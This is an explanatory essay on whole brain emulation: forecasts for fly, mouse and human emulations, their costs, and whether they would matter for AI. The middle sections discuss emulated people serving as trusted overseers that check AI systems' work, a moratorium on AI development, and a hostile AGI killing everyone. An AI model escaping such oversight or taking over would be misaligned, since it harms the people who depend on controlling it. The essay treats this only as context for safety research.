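In the web edition of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues avoid that mistake by naming experimental data as the main barrier. They expect emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, to be possible within the decade for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates three to eight years, as did the Allen Institute in May 2026 for the fly and the zebrafish.

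These three opinions are not independent, since Schons led the survey and Arkhipov and Shiu, who is now at Eon, co-wrote it. The survey also includes an appeal for funding. Its forecast seems reasonable for the larval zebrafish, where recordings already cover most of the brain and a map of the same fish is nearly finished. It looks optimistic for the adult fly, where single-neuron recordings cover only a tiny share of the brain.

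If emulating a small animal succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows for ten times the cost and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which could push the human date to the end of the century. The human budget is hard to reconcile with his own extrapolation for mapping, which puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, so he must be counting on much cheaper methods. He doubts that AI will speed up every part of the work, because much of it is slow chemistry on physical tissue. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not carry anyone's memories.

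Eon's timetable is far shorter. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Wellcome had set a goal of mapping a whole mouse connectome between 2033 and 2038, and the American mapping programme aims to have the infrastructure for one by 2033. Even Schons's cheap and fast version takes five years. Eon could well run 70 million model neurons by 2028, since the hardware exists, but it would have to guess nearly all of their connections, which would make the result a simulation rather than an emulation.

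Sceptics point out that the worm still has no convincing emulation. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record from than larger ones. That may be true of the worm, but the mouse's deep neurons are even harder to reach. The forecasts for mammals depend on learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and any date for a mouse emulation is little more than a guess until someone does that in a fish or a fly.

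## Would emulated brains matter for the development of AI?

Forecasts of when humans will be emulated matter to people who work on AI. Some hope that emulated brains would make AI safer, and others fear that the research will make it more dangerous. An emulated person would be a kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Brain research might also change engineered AGI long before anyone emulates a person.

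### Copying intelligence without understanding it

Nobody knows in detail how brains produce intelligence, but emulation might not require that knowledge, since a good enough copy of an intelligent brain would be intelligent whether or not its makers knew why. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap assumes that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), a short entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong, gives the simplest version of the argument, that engineers need only much faster processors and sharper scans.

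In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) expects that people trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its algorithms first, and that a programmer could then use those algorithms in an ordinary AI before the emulation was ready. In the comments on a later post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, someone who is evidently Byrnes also calls emulation without understanding impractical. As an example, he says that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor.

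The Pong example counts only against very detailed emulation. The Fudan team has run 86 billion simple model neurons, though far slower than real time. But deciding which details a model can leave out takes some theory. Minnick and colleagues, for example, could correct their fly model's response to odours only because they already knew how many cells a real odour activates.

This route has also lost much of its appeal because engineers have made AI very capable without copying a brain. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to believe that the first AGI will not be an emulation.

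### Emulated people as overseers

If people can't trust advanced AI systems, they might scan the brain of someone known for good judgement, run many copies, and have the copies check the AI systems' work or do safety research. Byrnes writes that with an emulation "we kinda know what we're getting". *Digital people could make AI safer* also defends the idea but concedes that digital people look a long way off. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the boldest claim for emulations, although it opposes the research. It counts an emulated person as a mostly aligned AGI, meaning one whose goals mostly fit human ones, and says that such a person could improve their own mind and then stop a hostile AGI from killing everyone.

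*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the LessWrong forum, examines these hopes in detail. Its author concludes that emulations will probably arrive too late to help, that they will cost far more than either people or AI, and that spending on them before AGI is probably not worthwhile. The memo covers only the period in which people first build AGI and then superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and leaves out the more distant future and the moral status of emulations. Most of the technical figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, and the author used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing.

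The cost estimate assumes a detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses change with experience. Storing the state of 170 trillion synapses takes 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the central figure of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour.

An emulated human brain could think at most about five times as fast as a person. The computer has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and the neuron calculations alone take 11 microseconds per update. Running at five times real speed leaves 20 microseconds for each update, but running at ten times real speed leaves only 10, which is too little. An hour of emulated thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

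At these costs, emulations would be too expensive to use as ordinary labour, but a few might still be affordable as trusted overseers. Running one emulation all year would cost about $350 million, which a government or a large AI company could pay if nobody else could do the job.

The memo gives more serious reasons to doubt that an emulation could be trusted. Scanning kills the person, and the copy is useful only if it stays faithful for as long as the work lasts. That requires "update rules", the author's term for rules describing how neurons and synapses change over hours and days. Researchers know much less about these than about how neurons fire. Since drugs such as benzodiazepines impair memory, small chemical errors in a model might also matter. A copy could seem normal for a minute and then prove to be what the author calls "effectively drunk or insane".

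The author also questions whether even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because engineers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more. The point about testing is fair, but the one about visibility is weaker, because an emulation would also run on a computer, where engineers could record every simulated neuron.

The author thinks upgrading an emulated person into a superintelligence looks no better. Making someone much smarter would change their brain far more than a drug does, and the effects would be very hard to interpret.

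### Which comes first?

Overseers are useful only if they arrive before, or very soon after, the AI systems they would oversee. The table compares two forecasts for human emulation with forecasts for AI made in 2026. Sandberg's date comes from *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. The AI forecasts come from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (reported by The Decoder in May); the memo; the forecasting site Metaculus (July); and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June).

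| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | Technology for human emulation | 2064 (median) |
| Clark | AI that builds its successor without people | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| The memo's author | AGI | Probably 2031–2036 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) |

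The forecasters define their events differently. The Forecasting Research Institute has a particularly demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

The Metaculus date for AGI is about 15 years before Schons's late-2040s date for emulation, and on Clark's view the gap could be close to 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's slower medians fall at about the same time as Schons's date, although the memo claims there is "essentially no overlap" between the two sets of dates.

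That overlap probably wouldn't help much. The late 2040s is Schons's optimistic date, and Sandberg's median is 14 years later than even the experts' date for AGI. If the first emulations combine data from many brains, as Schons expects, none would be a particular person others already had reason to trust.

A crash programme might bring emulation forward. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion of one such proposal, in which Sandberg took part. The memo's author accepts that funding on the scale of today's AI spending would change the dates but doubts that anyone will provide it before AGI.

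### Could AI close the gap itself?

If AGI comes first, it might do much of the remaining research. In the memo, a superintelligent AI makes tracing neurons and checking the results almost free. It also designs better experiments and writes faster simulation programs. The physical work would still take time:

| Step | Time | What AI can't skip |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments |
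| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each error means scanning and testing again |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

The steps have to happen largely in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The author considers six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic. Simulations of molecules could replace many of the experiments in dishes, but researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

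More equipment would speed up only some of this work. Scanning a human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would take four times as many. But testing whether a copy still thinks like the original after a year would require running it for a simulated year, which takes more than two months at five times real speed.

The memo's author doubts that even a superintelligence could scan a brain without slicing it, because any method would have to read about two petabytes of wiring data from structures as small as 15 nanometres. Light scatters too much to resolve such small structures deep in a living brain, and the best brain scanners are thousands of times too coarse. The author admits to not having looked hard at more exotic methods.

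AI could therefore shrink a gap of decades to a year or two. Even that is too long if AI keeps improving in the meantime, so the author thinks overseers could matter only if governments agreed to a worldwide moratorium on further AI development. Suppose that the moratorium has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, that emulation takes T = 12 months, and that spending $100 million in advance saves Δ = 0.3 months. The saving makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses during those 0.3 months. The probability of that is approximately

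hΔ × e^(−hT)

It is greatest when h is 1/12, where it comes to 0.3/(12 × 2.718), or 0.9 per cent. The author reduces this to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The other inputs are a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful, a 10 per cent chance of a moratorium if so, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The result is

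0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

Spending $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million, which the author considers probably too little to justify the expense. A grant of $10 million might be worthwhile, because its estimated benefit per dollar is five times as high.

This calculation helps show what the case for emulation depends on, but its answer is not robust. If the chances of usefulness and of a moratorium were each 30 per cent, the $100 million would do nine times as much good, which is more than the original estimate for the small grant.

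### Better algorithms from brain data

AI developers don't need to emulate a whole person if they can find out what makes brains efficient and copy that. The best-funded company attempting this is Flourish, which reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, June 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Bezos contributed $100 million and the company is valued at $2.5 billion, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), which cites Wired. Flourish's co-founder Thomas Reardon, who used to run Meta's work on neural interfaces, wants to build a synthetic brain that uses 50 watts or less and learns continuously. Flourish admits it has no results to show yet.

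According to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which also cites Wired, the company is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, repeated circuits in the brain's outer layer. It expects building a full counterpart of the human brain to take seven to ten years. Meanwhile, it is designing a memory system based on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, so that AI models can learn while in use.

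A faithful emulation would not deliver the energy savings. РБК-Україна reports that a brain uses about 20 watts and a single training chip about 30 times as much. At that rate, the memo's 20,000-chip emulation would draw 12 megawatts, or 240,000 times Flourish's target. To meet that target, Flourish would have to find a much simpler algorithm in the brain and run it on suitable hardware.

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that emulated brains would matter much for its development. An appendix to the memo, drafted mostly by Claude, lists 20 major advances in deep learning. It rates neuroscience as a strong influence on only two of them, the neural network itself (1958) and convolutional networks (1989), which process images. It rates the influence as weak for five more and absent for the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models.

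*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests another explanation for this record, that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to be useful. If so, its contribution could rise sharply once researchers understand how the cortex learns. The record therefore shows that AI can advance without neuroscience, but not how much a real breakthrough in neuroscience would help it.

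### Human-like values from brain data

In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what a program learns to pursue. Inborn drives play a similar role in people, for example by making company pleasant and loneliness painful. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a map of the brain's reward and social circuits could help engineers design better reward functions. Developers now often train language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which shape outward behaviour. The largest mapped pieces of mammalian brain come from the cortex, so they don't include the deeper structures that interest Marblestone and Payne.

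In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, someone who seems to be Byrnes suggests that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, while the inborn drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. He wants a connectome (a map of the brain's wiring) to show which ones to study first. He also thinks understanding these groups would help to make AI safe without making it much more capable, because developers can build powerful AI without that knowledge.

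The post's author replies that such research is probably safe only because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and would therefore leave the hardest parts of alignment unsolved. One of these is how to keep an AI's goals stable while it changes itself.

A reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggested that an AI could study an emulated brain to infer what people value. The memo's author sees little need for this, since language models have already learned a lot about human values from text and researchers can interview living people. That is a good argument against waiting for an emulation but a weaker one against studying human drives themselves, because a model can describe kindness accurately without being motivated by it.

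Zanichelli and colleagues list alignment among the reasons for pursuing emulation, but say only that alignment could "potentially" become easier. Schons first took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Because AI is developing so fast, he is now less certain that imparting human thought to it would align it with human values.

The idea has not yet been tested, and Byrnes acknowledges that finding the cells responsible for compassion in a connectome would require a theory of what to look for.

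### The danger of partial success

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* holds that a faithful emulation would be extremely valuable. But to build one, researchers would have to reproduce many features of the brain, and they would solve the easier problems first. It calls the results partial brain emulations. These could be as small as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. If a partial emulation captured something that makes people intelligent, AI developers could use it whether or not it was faithful to a person.

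The author guesses that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would do harm, and that only something close to complete success would do good. A project that makes progress is much more likely to end up somewhere in the middle.

Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make this worse, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it work like a human. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then gradually diverge as its artificial learning rules took over. Brunton and colleagues' worm network, which walked like a fly after training, is a harmless example of the same problem.

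The author doubts that a programme large enough to succeed could keep its methods secret, so secrecy may not prevent the release of something dangerous. The programme could instead leave out learning altogether, but that would produce something like a "one-minute-human", perhaps about as useful as a current language model.

In the comments, Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at emulating whole people would probably be harmful, but he objects to treating all the research alike. His concern is the cortex's learning algorithm, which thousands of small studies already examine, so he expects a whole-brain map to add little danger. The post's author concedes that mapping alone may do more good than harm. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about strategy. The author puts more weight on delaying AGI, while Byrnes thinks a permanent delay is very unlikely and will accept a small risk of speeding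 up AI for progress on alignment.

The memo's much less alarming estimate is that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The two views are compatible, because the memo estimates the effect of an average investment in a small field, while the post is about a project that gets most of the way to emulating a brain. On this reasoning, another fly connectome is little cause for concern. Flourish is a better example of the danger described in the post, since its stated aim is to find the brain's algorithms and put them into AI products.

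### What the fly adds

Anyone can download the fly's wiring diagram, so if connectomes contained an easy improvement for AI, the fly would be a good place to look for it. РБК-Україна reports that a fruit fly's network was ten times as efficient as a transformer, but the article doesn't name the study, the task or the kind of efficiency measured, so the claim can't be used as evidence.

The studies with published details are less impressive. The walking controller FlyGM outperformed a rewired network, but the method of rewiring may explain the difference. Dhiman found practically no advantage for fly wiring, and Ye's digit reader probably did slightly worse than a simple program would. None of these studies shows a gain for a large, general-purpose AI model.

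A simulation of 166,700 neurons is also a poor guide to what leading AI models can do. The male fly's map has about 124 million synapses between identified neurons, while Schons estimates that leading AI models had around a trillion parameters in late 2025, or about 8,000 parameters for each of those synapses. The tasks differ even more. A fly's circuits help it find food and avoid collisions, and whether a simulation can reproduce that behavior is not evidence of whether a language model can write software or plan an attack.

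The fly simulation doesn't show whether people can control a large AI model. Fly modellers have the wiring but lack most of the synaptic strengths. AI engineers know every connection strength in their models and can record or change any unit, but they still often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. A complete map of a brain would therefore not guarantee that people could predict or control that brain.

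The fly research shows why good test scores aren't enough to tell AI engineers how a model works. Lappalainen and colleagues' trained networks had the same wiring and nearly the same scores, but they detected motion in different ways. An engineer who wants to know how an AI model reaches its answers likewise has to predict the effect of changing parts of it, then make the changes and check the result.
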